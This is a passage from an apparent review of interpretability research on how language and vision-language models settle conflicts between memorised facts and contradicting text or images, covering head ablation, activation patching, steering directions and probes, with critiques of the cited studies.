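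Vo and colleagues take this as confirmation that the encoder detects the extra leg and that the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge. The evidence that the encoder detects the leg is fairly convincing for this model, but if the five-legged pictures went through an extra round of editing, as in the main test, the probe may have learned to recognise traces of the editing. The evidence that memorised knowledge overrides the count is weaker. On plain rectangles, where memory favours neither answer, the probe was right every time in the last layer, but the VLM was right only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model often failed to use a count that was available inside it, even when no prior favoured the wrong answer.

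The probe also had an advantage over the model because it read an average over the token positions, whereas the model forms its answer at the last one. Evidence of a fifth leg could be present at the image positions even if no attention head copies it to the last position.

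## Interventions inside text models

Most experiments inside text models use short prompts about simple facts such as capital cities. They build on an account of how a model recalls a fact when nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". They used two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, each with about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

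Recall begins at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues converted the vector at this position into a list of its highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of the top 50 words that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the output of the early MLP layers at this position cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention layers cut it by less than 30%. The early MLP layers therefore add many facts about the subject, regardless of which one is needed to answer the prompt.

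The rest of the process takes place at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Geva and colleagues blocked this position from attending to other tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject's name, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking attention to the name lowered it by up to 60%, but only in later layers. So the last position first receives the relation the prompt asks about, and attention heads then use it to extract the matching fact from the subject. For 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer's output had the final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for the MLP layers.

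In this last step, the heads must select the answer from many candidates rather than just copy it, because the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens in the subject's vector. Some heads also seem to store facts. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked the subject directly to the answer.

The roles of MLP and attention layers differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-style models but finds that Qwen models hold factual associations more in their attention layers. This matters for the comparison with images because VLMs such as Qwen2.5-VL are built on Qwen backbones.

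### Where a contradicting sentence comes in

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) extended the account to prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:". They kept only countries whose capital the model could name correctly. In GPT-2 XL, the early steps looked much the same as before. Early MLP layers enriched the tokens, and the question's relation and subject reached the last position. In the middle and late layers, the last position also received information from the contradicting sentence.

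When the model answered "Paris", blocking its attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, while blocking its attention to "France" in the same sentence made "Paris" less probable. The false sentence therefore helped both answers, because it supplied "Rome" to copy and repeated the name from which the model recalls "Paris". This may partly explain why models in the answer tests often kept the old answer when only a name in the passage had changed.

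Jin and colleagues also tried prompts with a true sentence followed by a false one. GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. It mostly copied this answer from the true sentence and no longer extracted it from the country's name, so an answer that agrees with memory can come from the context.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) converted the vector at the last position into word scores after every layer in 31 models. The scores for the remembered capital and the capital supplied in the context moved clearly apart only in the second half of the network. The study measured the models' internal states but did not intervene on them. It shows where a preference for one word over the other appears, but the model could have chosen between the two answers earlier, in some other form.

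### Heads for memory and heads for context

If attention heads carry both answers to the last position, some heads may specialise in memory and others in context. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for such heads using about 63,000 prompts that paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland.

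Their main model, Pythia-1.4B, has 384 heads. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so Yu and colleagues could calculate how much each one raised the scores of "Warsaw" and "London". On 200 prompts, a few heads consistently favoured one of the two. The researchers then multiplied the output of a single head by a chosen factor. With a factor of −0.7 on head 7 of layer 15, which favoured the remembered capital, context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% of the full set and memory answers fell from 43% to 4%.

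Because the factor is negative, the head subtracts some of what it would normally add. Reversing this one head is enough to suppress "Warsaw", but this doesn't show that the head normally determines which of the two answers the model gives. Strengthening the head worked poorly, raising memory answers only to about 50%.

The head promotes geographical words in general. When Yu and colleagues applied the same factor to a dataset of mixed facts, such as which company developed a product, the model gave fewer answers from both context and memory, and more invalid ones. So the head probably helps the model recall places rather than making it favor memory in general.

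Jin and colleagues made the stronger claim that memory heads and context heads may play mutually exclusive roles. They used path patching, a more careful method, to find these heads. They ran each prompt twice, once as written and once with the false capital replaced by a placeholder. In a third run, they kept every head but one at its original output and gave the remaining head its output from the placeholder run. The change in the two answers' scores measured that head's contribution without interference from the others.

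Jin and colleagues next set to zero the outputs of heads that worked against the source they wanted the model to use, either memory or context. On capitals, this raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7% on average over eight models, and removing a different set of heads raised the share from context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads chosen on capitals also helped with other facts, which they took as a sign that the heads are universal. But the benefit varied by type of fact. In GPT-2 XL, the share of answers from memory rose from 59.2% to 97.9% on capitals but only from 41.5% to 53.1% on continents.

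A third early study, *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), points to a different split. It used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". According to the paper, a few attention heads determine the outcome mainly by strengthening or weakening the copying of "Google", while recall of "Apple" stays about the same.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced most of the original findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the attention heads were far less specialised. One head clearly promoted the context answer, but several shared in supporting the memory answer. The original intervention also failed on topics that were rare in the original dataset.

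The wording of the prompt is a further problem, because a ranking of heads made with one wording may not hold for another. Ortu and colleagues' prompts repeat a sentence almost word for word, so a head that merely completes repeated sentences would look like a context head. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second half into a question, the context answer's score dropped markedly. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the form of the question shifted the rate of memory answers by up to 95 percentage points in one model.

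### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested directly whether heads in Gemma-2b keep their roles across two kinds of conflict about capitals. The context was either a single sentence giving a false capital or a fluent passage supporting it with further detail. They switched off one head at a time and recorded the change in the probability of the answer given in the context.

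| Head switched off | Change with a single sentence | Change with a full passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

These are the four heads whose removal most helped the context answer in the single-sentence test. With a full passage, removing two of them hurt the context answer and made the memory answer more probable. (Li, Chen and Tong call the four "context heads" because removing them favours the context. In the terms used by Jin and colleagues, they would be memory heads.)

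The reversal could be a side effect of damage. With a full passage, the remembered capital started at a probability of only 0.03, so almost any disturbance would push it up. But damage alone doesn't explain why removing the other two heads still helped the context answer. The same head seems able to support memory in one prompt and context in another, depending on what it receives from earlier layers.

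Interventions also did not combine reliably. Li, Chen and Tong ranked the components whose individual removal favoured memory, then removed several at once in the full-passage test. The probability of the memory answer rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one removal and to 0.24 with three, but fell to 0.14 with ten.

They explain both results with a small theoretical model that has two layers and one head in each. The model learns two tasks: recalling the fact that goes with a subject, and copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. Its second head can do both, because the same weights hold the stored facts and the rule for copying. When a prompt contains both a known subject and a token to copy, the model gives the memory answer if

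$$e^{C_1}C_3<e^{C_2}C_4$$

and the copied answer if the inequality is reversed. $C_1$ and $C_2$ determine how much attention the head gives to the token to copy and to the subject. $C_3$ and $C_4$ are the strengths with which it promotes the copied answer and the remembered one. If $C_3$ and $C_4$ are equal, $C_1=2$ and $C_2=1$, the copied answer wins by a factor of about 2.7.

Copying also needs the first head, which marks the token that came after the trigger word. Switching off the first head ends the copying, and the second head recalls the fact instead. An experimenter who classifies both as copying heads and removes them together also destroys the recall.

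This led Li, Chen and Tong to a method called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice". It first uses only four examples to select a few heads whose scaling helps the model use the desired source in every kind of conflict tested. It then runs the prompt once without changes and saves the outputs of these heads. In a second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, so that the size and direction of each correction don't depend on the other corrections.

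In tests with full passages and six kinds of fact, JuICE raised Gemma-2b's average rate of memory answers from 0.2% to 73.4%. Jin and colleagues' pruning method reached 42.4%, and a version of JuICE that ran only once reached 52.7%. Although the heads were chosen using only questions about capitals, the gains extended to athletes, authors and companies. So some heads keep a steady influence across the conflicts tested, but experimenters have to check this in each kind of conflict rather than assume it from a ranking in one.

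Contradictions within memory may work in a similar way. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces them to a few attention heads in the final layers, but the effect is more concentrated in some models than in others. The paper tentatively suggests that separate circuits recall the conflicting facts and that the strongest signal determines the output.

### A single direction for the choice

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the mechanism that chooses between memory and context, rather than the parts of the model that supply each answer. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", a question, and an instruction either to answer only from the context or to ignore it. The two versions of a prompt differed only in the instruction, so any difference in the answer had to come from how the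 model handled that instruction.

After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B followed both instructions well, with a pair accuracy of about 90 to 95%.

#### Finding the layers

Minder and colleagues then patched the outputs of attention layers at the last position. They copied values from the run with "ignore the context" into the run with "only listen to the context", and vice versa. Replacing the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to change the model's answer from "London" to "Paris", or from "Paris" to "London".

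These layers might retrieve the answer itself, or they might only encode which source to use. When the experimenters switched the model to using the context, "London" remained improbable until after layer 24. The switch took effect well before the answer appeared, which suggests that the layers only encode which source to use.

To find where the model retrieves each answer, Minder and colleagues kept the instruction constant and changed either the country in the question or the false capital in the statement. The memory answer and the context answer entered at partly different layers, but neither could be patched in without layer 24. They suggest that this layer loads one answer or the other depending on a choice made earlier in the model. If they are right, this would explain why an attention head could favor the memory answer in one kind of conflict and the context answer in another.

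#### Finding and using the direction

In the next step they tried to reduce the choice to one number. They took the residual stream at the last position after layer 16 and looked for a direction $u$, a vector of length one, along which the two instructions differ. The part of a state $h$ that lies along $u$ is $uu^\top h$. They replaced this part in one run with the corresponding part from the run with the opposite instruction:

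$$\tilde h_t=(I-uu^\top)h_t+uu^\top h_s$$

Here $h_t$ is the state in the run being changed, $h_s$ is the state in the run that supplies the new value, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Minder and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted $u$ until the replacement made the model give the answer that fits the other instruction.

With $u$ in hand, they no longer needed a second run. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along $u$ to a constant:

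$$\tilde h=(I-uu^\top)h+c\,u$$

The constant $c$ is 6 for the context and −6 for memory. For example, if a state had only two components, −4 and 3, and $u$ pointed along the first, setting $c=6$ would change the state to 6 and 3. The second component, which could carry the country or the relation, would stay the same.

With this intervention, the fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when it received written instructions. The same direction worked in the chat model before fine-tuning, which reached 73% without examples, much better than with written instructions. In the base model (the version before any training to follow instructions), the direction failed completely when the prompt had no examples but worked very well with ten. Minder and colleagues used the same procedure to find one direction for Gemma-2 9B and another for Mistral 7B.

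An optimiser can sometimes find a direction that changes a model's answers even though the model does not normally use it. Two results are evidence against that here. The direction worked in models that were not used to learn it. Across versions of Llama, those whose states differed more along $u$ under the two instructions did better on the task, with a correlation of 0.908.

It is less clear how far the direction explains ordinary errors, made when the prompt doesn't say which source to use. Setting the value along $u$ to −6 makes the model answer from memory without any instruction, but this doesn't show that the value is low when a model ignores a news article about a new minister. Minder and colleagues also leave open whether the direction affects other kinds of instruction-following.

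### Neurons that hold back copying

Some control over copying may also sit close to the output. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied "entropy neurons", units in the last MLP layer that affect how confident a model is but barely change how it ranks the possible words. They replaced these neurons' activity with its average and compared the result with that of doing the same to 100 random, equally sized sets of neurons.

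In Phi-1.5, a small model, removing 12 entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more than removing nearly all the random sets of neurons, and most of the changes were towards the context. However, only 0.4% of memory answers became context answers, compared with 0.2% for the random sets. The shift was larger among answers that had matched neither source, at 2.5% compared with 0.3%. Entropy neurons seem to restrain copying a little, but they can't account for much of the conflict between memory and context.

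### What this predicts for images

If a VLM's backbone chooses between memory and a picture the way Llama chooses between memory and a document, then a direction learned only from documents should also work on the five-legged horse. Setting it towards the context should make the model answer "five", and setting it towards memory should make it answer "four". Patching should also locate the choice in the same layers for both kinds of input. *Seeing or Knowing?* runs the visual version of this experiment.

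Even if the intervention had only a weak effect on pictures, models could still use the same mechanism to choose between context and prior knowledge for both text and pictures. An attention head can copy "London" from a sentence that contains the word, but a picture of a five-legged horse has no token for "five" to copy. Minder and colleagues' models were generally better at giving the context answer when the context stated it outright than when they had to work it out from a changed step in a sum. Counting legs is closer to the second case. If information about the fifth leg never reached the language model backbone, steering the model towards the context could only replace "four" with another guess.

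A strong effect on pictures would also be hard to interpret. The direction comes from instructions to use or ignore the context, so it could work on pictures simply because the backbone handles such instructions the same way for every input. When it has no such instructions, the model might still make errors on pictures for a different reason than on documents, such as visual evidence that is too weak to compete with the language prior.

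The account of recall also implies that naming the subject in the question should make the expected answer more common, even when the picture stays the same. Early MLP layers add stored facts at the tokens of a name, so the word "horse" should make "four legs" available from the first layers on. When the question has only "this animal", the backbone has to identify the animal from the image before it can recall anything about horses. Vo and colleagues found a small drop in accuracy after adding names to their pictures, which fits this prediction.

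## Interventions inside vision-language models

Several teams have repeated the text experiments on VLMs, with a counterfactual image in place of the false sentence. The models usually follow the image, so most of the findings come from cases where the model answered from the picture rather than from memory, and far fewer from errors like saying the five-legged horse has four legs.

### Heads that favour the image and heads that favour memory

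In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used pictures of absurd scenes from the WHOOPS! collection. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence to suit the ordinary version of the scene. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and its sentence is "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" reached 26%.

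The paper excludes items on which the unusual word outscored the usual one even without a picture, leaving about 430 items for each of two models. With the picture present, the usual word still scored higher on 27% of items in LLaVA-NeXT. For Gemma3-12B, the paper gives two figures, 24% and 18%.

Ortu and colleagues converted each component's output at the last position into word scores to find the components responsible. Attention layers mostly favoured the image and MLP layers mostly favoured memory. Both effects were strongest near the end of the network. This fits the account from text models, in which attention heads copy from the context and MLP layers supply stored facts.

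They then picked the 20 heads that most favoured each answer. In LLaVA-NeXT, the image-favouring heads directed 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for the memory-favouring heads and 22% for the average head. At the last position, the intervention multiplied the image heads' attention weights on the image by $1-\lambda$ and the memory heads' attention weights on the text by $1+\lambda$. The strongest setting, $\lambda=3$, quadrupled the memory heads' weights on the text and multiplied the image heads' weights on the image by −2, similar to the negative factor that Yu and colleagues applied to a single head in Pythia.

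With this intervention, the usual word scored higher than the unusual one on 74% of items in LLaVA-NeXT and 83% in Gemma3. Reversing the intervention lowered that share in LLaVA-NeXT from 27% to 16%. Making the same change to 100 random heads had little effect.

However, these percentages compare only two words. At $\lambda=3$ in LLaVA-NeXT, the usual word's average rank among all possible words dropped from 3rd to 31st. The intervention moved "sun" below "moon", but on many items the model's top-ranked word was probably neither.

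Intervening on the last three MLP layers hardly changed the results, although MLP layers near the output favour memory. *Competition of Mechanisms*, the earlier text study with the same lead author, also attributed the outcome mainly to a few attention heads.

The image heads also attend to the part of the picture that contradicts common sense. When the experimenters blanked out the patches that these heads attended to most, LLaVA-NeXT's share of memory answers rose to about 80%, while blanking out random patches had little effect. Jin and colleagues had similarly made "Paris" more probable in GPT-2 XL by blocking the model's attention to "Rome".

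Ortu and colleagues argue that the model uses these heads specifically for conflicts. When they removed the heads' attention to the image, accuracy stayed at 84% and 87% on ordinary yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contains an object. With no image, accuracy fell to 50%. But other heads may have supplied the information for such simple questions, so the image heads could still be active in ordinary vision without being necessary for it.

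The heads seem to matter for more than one kind of conflict. A second search, on photographs of recoloured objects, found 13 of the same 20 image heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 of the same 20 in Gemma3. The memory heads overlapped less, at 10 of 20.

### The blue strawberry

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with those recoloured objects, from the Visual-Counterfact dataset. They asked two questions about each of 467 pictures. For a picture of a blue strawberry, the correct answer to "What color is this strawberry here?" is "blue", and the correct answer to "What color is a strawberry usually?" is "red".

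All five VLMs they tested answered the first question well, whether the picture was normal or recoloured. They also answered the second question well when the strawberry was red. When it was blue, their accuracy on the second question dropped to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because they tended to give the visible colour. Li and colleagues saw the same error with the red watermelon.

For the experiments inside the models, Lietzow and colleagues kept only the pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly, leaving 73 to 212 pictures per model.

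#### Measuring the effect of a patch

They ran the model on the same picture with both questions and copied internal values at the last position from one run into the other. For each run they computed Δ, the score of the usual colour minus the score of the visible colour. The restoration score is

$$R=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

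where the target is the run that receives the copied value and the source is the run that supplies it. Suppose that Δ is −4 for the "here" question and +2 for the "usually" question. If copying one head's output from the "usually" run into the "here" run moves Δ from −4 to −1, the restoration score is 3/6, or 0.5, so this one head closes half the gap. A score of 1 means that the patch reproduces the source run's preference completely, and a negative score means that it pushes the wrong way.

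Patching the whole residual stream one layer at a time produced most of the effect in a stretch of 7 to 16 layers that began 52 to 76% of the way through the network. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that the two answers separated only in the second half of their text models.

Copying the "here" state into the "usually" run changed half of the answers at an earlier layer than patching in the opposite direction, by 3 layers in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 19 in LLaVA-NeXT. Lietzow and colleagues infer that the visible colour is available first and that an answer from memory needs further processing. Both questions name the strawberry, so the delay is probably not due to slow recognition of pictured subjects, which Paraselli and colleagues study.

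#### Switching off the heads

Next they patched each head separately and calculated its average restoration score in each direction. Most heads scored close to zero. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads were outliers by more than two standard deviations on a measure that combined the two directions. Most of these outliers were "promoting" heads, which moved the answer towards the one in the source run, and the rest were "suppressing" heads, which moved it away.

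Finally, they set the outputs of all the promoting heads to zero at the last position. These heads make up 1.6 to 3.8% of the heads in each model.

| Model | Pictures kept | Correct on "usually" with a recoloured picture | Heads switched off | Memory answers changed | Image answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73 | 17.7% | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 212 | 55.7% | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
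| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 21.7% | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 32.4% | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 44.6% | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models mostly answered "blue" to both questions. Switching off the suppressing heads had much less effect, changing at most 19.2% of memory answers.

In the two model families tested at two sizes, the larger model was better at ignoring the picture and somewhat less dependent on the promoting heads. But LLaVA-NeXT did far worse than the Qwen model of the same size, so size can't be the whole explanation. The larger models also relied less on any single head. One head in PaliGemma 3B changed 58.7% of memory answers, while no single head in Qwen2.5-VL 7B changed more than 9.4%.

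Lietzow and colleagues think MLP layers amplify stored knowledge but play a smaller part than heads in the choice of answer. This describes most of their models well, but in Qwen2.5-VL 3B, switching off the promoting MLP layers changed 74.0% of memory answers, not far below the figure for heads.

#### What the heads do

A few late heads change the answer by adding the name of a colour to the residual stream. When the experimenters converted the difference in such a head's output between the two questions into word scores, the visible colour was among the top 20 words on more than 80% of items. For most of the other heads, the visible colour was almost never in the top 20, although the answer depended on those heads too. Lietzow and colleagues therefore distinguish "routing" heads, which affect what information the model uses, from later "writing" heads, which add the answer. Minder and colleagues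 found the same order in Llama, with the choice of source coming before the answer.

The routing works differently across the VLMs. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the selected heads' attention to the image fell by 19 to 24 percentage points when the question included the word "usually". In PaliGemma, the selected heads' attention barely changed, so the difference must lie in the information they took from the same positions.

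#### The repetition on absurd scenes

To check that the heads were not specific to colour, Lietzow and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on 42 pictures from WHOOPS!. One shows a snowplow clearing sand, so the two questions should produce "snow" and "sand". For each model, they kept the pictures for which its two answers differed, which left only 17 to 33.

The new search found most of the same promoting heads, from 20 of 24 in LLaVA-NeXT to all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. Switching off the promoting heads changed 38.1 to 59.3% of memory answers and 3.7 to 14.3% of image answers. The difference was statistically significant in every model except LLaVA-NeXT. So the heads are not specific to colour words, although the effect is smaller here and the samples are small.

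### Is the competition more balanced in text models?

Lietzow and colleagues contrast this lopsided result with the relatively balanced trade-off they see in text models. They cite Jin and colleagues, who could push models about equally far towards memory or context by removing different attention heads. If the contrast held, it would be evidence that VLMs settle conflicts with pictures differently from conflicts with documents. However, much of the contrast may come from how the two teams selected and worded their items.

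The strawberry experiment includes a picture only if the model first reports the visible colour correctly. It therefore excludes every error in which memory displaces the image, such as reporting four legs on a five-legged horse, although "language prior" usually refers to these errors. In the remaining pictures the colour is easy to see and the "here" question asks for it directly, so "blue" probably leads "red" by a wide margin. Damage large enough to overturn a narrow lead for "red" could then leave "blue" in front, even if it weakened both answers equally.

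The wording of the questions is another problem. Questions with "here" and "usually" call for different answers, so the promoting heads may simply make the model respond to the word "usually". Without the effect of that word, the model would have only a question about the colour of a strawberry and a picture of a blue one, and "blue" would be a sensible answer. If the heads do work this way, they have more in common with the direction that Minder and colleagues found using two opposite instructions than with a store of facts. The test on WHOOPS! can't settle this because it uses the same kind of question pair.

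Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest asking each question about both the normal and the recoloured picture. This would test whether the heads matter more in a conflict than the separate effects of question and picture would predict.

As a partial check, they also kept the question constant, swapped the recoloured picture for the normal one, and searched for heads again. Switching off the promoting heads from this search changed 1.8 to 40.6% of image answers, which they note is still well below the 68 to 96% of memory answers changed in the main experiment.

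But that comparison involves two different sets of heads. The effects of switching off the new set on both kinds of answer are more informative:

| Model | Memory answers changed | Image answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 25.7% | 1.8% |

The asymmetry is reversed in the Qwen and LLaVA models, which seem to have some heads that matter mainly for image answers and others mainly for memory answers. This is much closer to what Jin and colleagues reported for text. Only the PaliGemma models keep the original pattern.

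The image answer also needs attention heads, so it is misleading to think of it as a default. The last position contains no information about the picture until heads copy it there, directly or through other positions. A more likely explanation for the main result is that many heads carry the colour, so the rest can make up for the loss of a few.

When Jin and colleagues gave text models bare false sentences, the models split almost evenly between the answer in the context and the one from memory, but text models lean much further towards the context when it is more convincing. Lietzow and colleagues mention the parallel with the work of Xie and colleagues, whose models readily accepted coherent passages that contradicted memory. Gemma-2b almost never answered from memory when Li, Chen and Tong gave it full passages.

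A clear photograph of a blue strawberry may be more like such a passage than like a bare sentence. If so, the lopsided result is due to the strength of the evidence, and we can infer little from the contrast with Jin and colleagues about whether VLMs treat pictures and text differently.

### The yellow answer to a blue banana

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, sought to explain the opposite error, in which a VLM is shown a blue banana and answers "yellow". They tested ten VLMs with up to 72 billion parameters on 493 recoloured objects from the same dataset, asking what colour each object was.

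Even here, the visible colour outscored the usual one in the last layer on 58 to 96% of items, depending on the model. The weakest models improved most with size. InternVL2 rose from 58% with 8 billion parameters to 87% with 26 billion, and Qwen2-VL from 75% with 7 billion to 96% with 72 billion. LLaVA-v1.5 scored 91% with both 7 and 13 billion.

#### Whether the colour is there

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested whether the models had failed to perceive the colour when they answered "yellow" by comparing each model's internal states for the recoloured picture and the normal one. On average, the two states differed about as much when the model got the colour wrong as when it got it right. The researchers also trained linear probes on the seven smaller models. A tenth of the way through the network, the probes already separated the pictures well, with an AUC (area under the curve, where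 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of at least 0.86. The probes were about equally confident whether the model got the colour right or wrong.

They conclude that the models encode the colour but fail to use it, which Li and colleagues call a utilization failure. Vo and colleagues concluded something similar from their probe for the fifth leg. Neither measure shows that the model encoded "blue" in particular, since other differences between the edited and original pictures could also affect the result. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a better test.

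They also found that, across seven models, the success rate correlated strongly with the gap between the two colours' final scores (0.85) but not with the strength of encoding (0.20). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they count an answer as a success when the visible colour has the higher final score, which makes the strong correlation close to true by definition.

#### Patching in a normal banana

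In their patching experiment, they ran the model on the yellow banana, saved its internal states at one layer, and inserted them into the run on the blue banana. Replacing the states at every position changed the answer from the visible colour to the usual colour on 60 to 84% of items. Replacing only the image positions had almost the same effect in most models, while replacing only the text positions changed no more than 2% of answers.

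This shows that colour information passes through the image positions at that layer, but not how the model weighs the image against memory, because "yellow" is both the colour in the normal picture and the colour that memory supplies. Even a model with no prior about bananas would switch to "yellow" after receiving the states from a picture of a yellow banana.

For the same reason, it isn't surprising that no patch moved an answer from the usual colour to the visible one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take this to confirm that the layer's influence runs in one direction, but they copied states only from normal pictures, which contain nothing that would favour "blue". The strawberry experiment avoids this problem by keeping the picture the same and changing only the question.

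Patching only the last position changed no more than 1% of answers, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that this standard method from text models fails in VLMs. That seems too general, since Lietzow and colleagues patched only the last position and got strong effects, including when they changed the picture and kept the question the same. The results probably differ because the two groups patched at different depths. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose their layers from the points where the visible colour first overtook the usual one, which in LLaVA-NeXT was about 40% of the way through the model. Lietzow and colleagues saw most of their effect beyond the halfway point. If later heads still have to copy the colour from the image positions, replacing the last position too early changes nothing, because those heads bring in "blue" anyway. Geva and colleagues saw a similar dependence on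 depth in text models.

#### Steering towards the altered picture

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by steering. They averaged the internal states for recoloured pictures, subtracted the average for normal pictures, and added a multiple of the difference at every position. In a second method, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an internal state into many separate features, to strengthen some features and weaken others.

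On 293 new items, the first method raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points in three models, and the second by 2.0 to 3.8. The models already scored between 83.6% and 88.4%, so they had limited room to improve. These gains are for the best of the layers tested, which probably makes the methods look a little better than they are.

Steering worked best early in the network. In InternVL2, the first method gained 3.4 points at layer 3 but only 0.3 at layer 26. It is therefore hard to credit the gains to a better choice between image and memory. Steering at layer 3 may just make the unusual colour more pronounced, which would help a model with weak visual evidence as well as one that fails to use good evidence. The steering direction was also made from altered and normal pictures, not from instructions to use or ignore the context, so the result doesn't show whether the mechanism that Minder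 and colleagues found in Llama also works on pictures.

### Signals of a conflict

A model might also represent that two sources disagree, whichever one it follows. Tang and colleagues looked for such a signal in three VLMs that write out long chains of reasoning. They automatically marked the stretches of reasoning that relied on contradictory facts. They then trained linear probes to detect from the model's internal state whether a conflict was active and whether it was between image and memory, text and memory, or image and text.

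The linear probes detected each kind of conflict with an AUC between 0.93 and 0.99 on whole stretches of text. They were much less reliable on single tokens, and in one analysis they missed about two thirds of the tokens in conflicts between image and memory. All three kinds of conflict were easiest to detect in roughly the same middle-to-late layers. This is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because many unrelated kinds of information are also easiest to read from those layers.

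When Tang and colleagues combined the signals over a whole answer, they correctly identified every text-memory conflict in two of the models. They more often confused the two kinds of conflict that involve an image. In one model, they mistook 25.1% of image-text conflicts for image-memory conflicts.

The states during text-memory and image-memory conflicts therefore differ enough for a probe to tell them apart, but it is unclear whether the model resolves the conflicts with different components. The text-memory items don't depend on visual evidence and had shorter answers on average, so a probe could succeed by detecting the type of task. An experiment to rule this out would need to use the same fact and question in both versions and change only the form of the evidence.

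Tang and colleagues also steered the models towards one source or the other. They generally had more success steering towards the source that the benchmark treats as reliable, which was the image in image-memory conflicts and memory in text-memory conflicts. Because the benchmark fixed which source was right in each kind of conflict, this difference between images and text may have nothing to do with the type of input.

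### Choosing between a picture and a caption

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, studied conflicts between an image and its caption, which don't involve memory. For example, they paired a photograph of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asked models either what the image showed or what the caption said. Here too, a linear probe on late layers could detect whether the image and caption agreed.

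One study found attention heads, which it called "router heads", that support whichever source the question asks about. Multiplying the output of one such head in Qwen2.5-VL by ten raised the model's accuracy on questions about the image from 34.5% to 44.5% on one set of photographs, and on questions about the caption from 86.0% to 92.3% on another. Other heads always favoured the image or always favoured the caption.

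The heads in Hua and colleagues' study may not be the same as the routing heads of Lietzow and colleagues, although both studies used Qwen2.5-VL. With a photograph and a caption, the heads only have to select one of two inputs. To answer the "usually" question about the strawberry, the model must set aside its only evidence about colour and recall a fact. A head could help with the first task but not the second, and Hua and colleagues did not test their heads on conflicts with memory.

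None of these five studies reports switching off the same heads in one model under both a document conflict and an image conflict. A fairly simple experiment could do this with the nine promoting heads in Qwen2.5-VL 3B, by replacing the picture of a blue strawberry with the sentence "This strawberry is blue" and asking again what colour a strawberry usually is. If switching off the heads changed "red" to "blue" here too, the two conflicts would share at least the components that act on the word "usually". To learn whether they also share the cause of ordinary errors, researchers would have to repeat the test with a neutral question, on pictures and sentences that the model currently gets wrong.

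## The same fact in a sentence and in a picture

The studies so far mostly tested documents and pictures with different facts and on different models. Li and colleagues gave the same VLMs the same contradicting fact, once as a picture and once as a sentence. The backbone, question and remembered answer stayed the same, which makes the two results much easier to compare.

### One item in two forms

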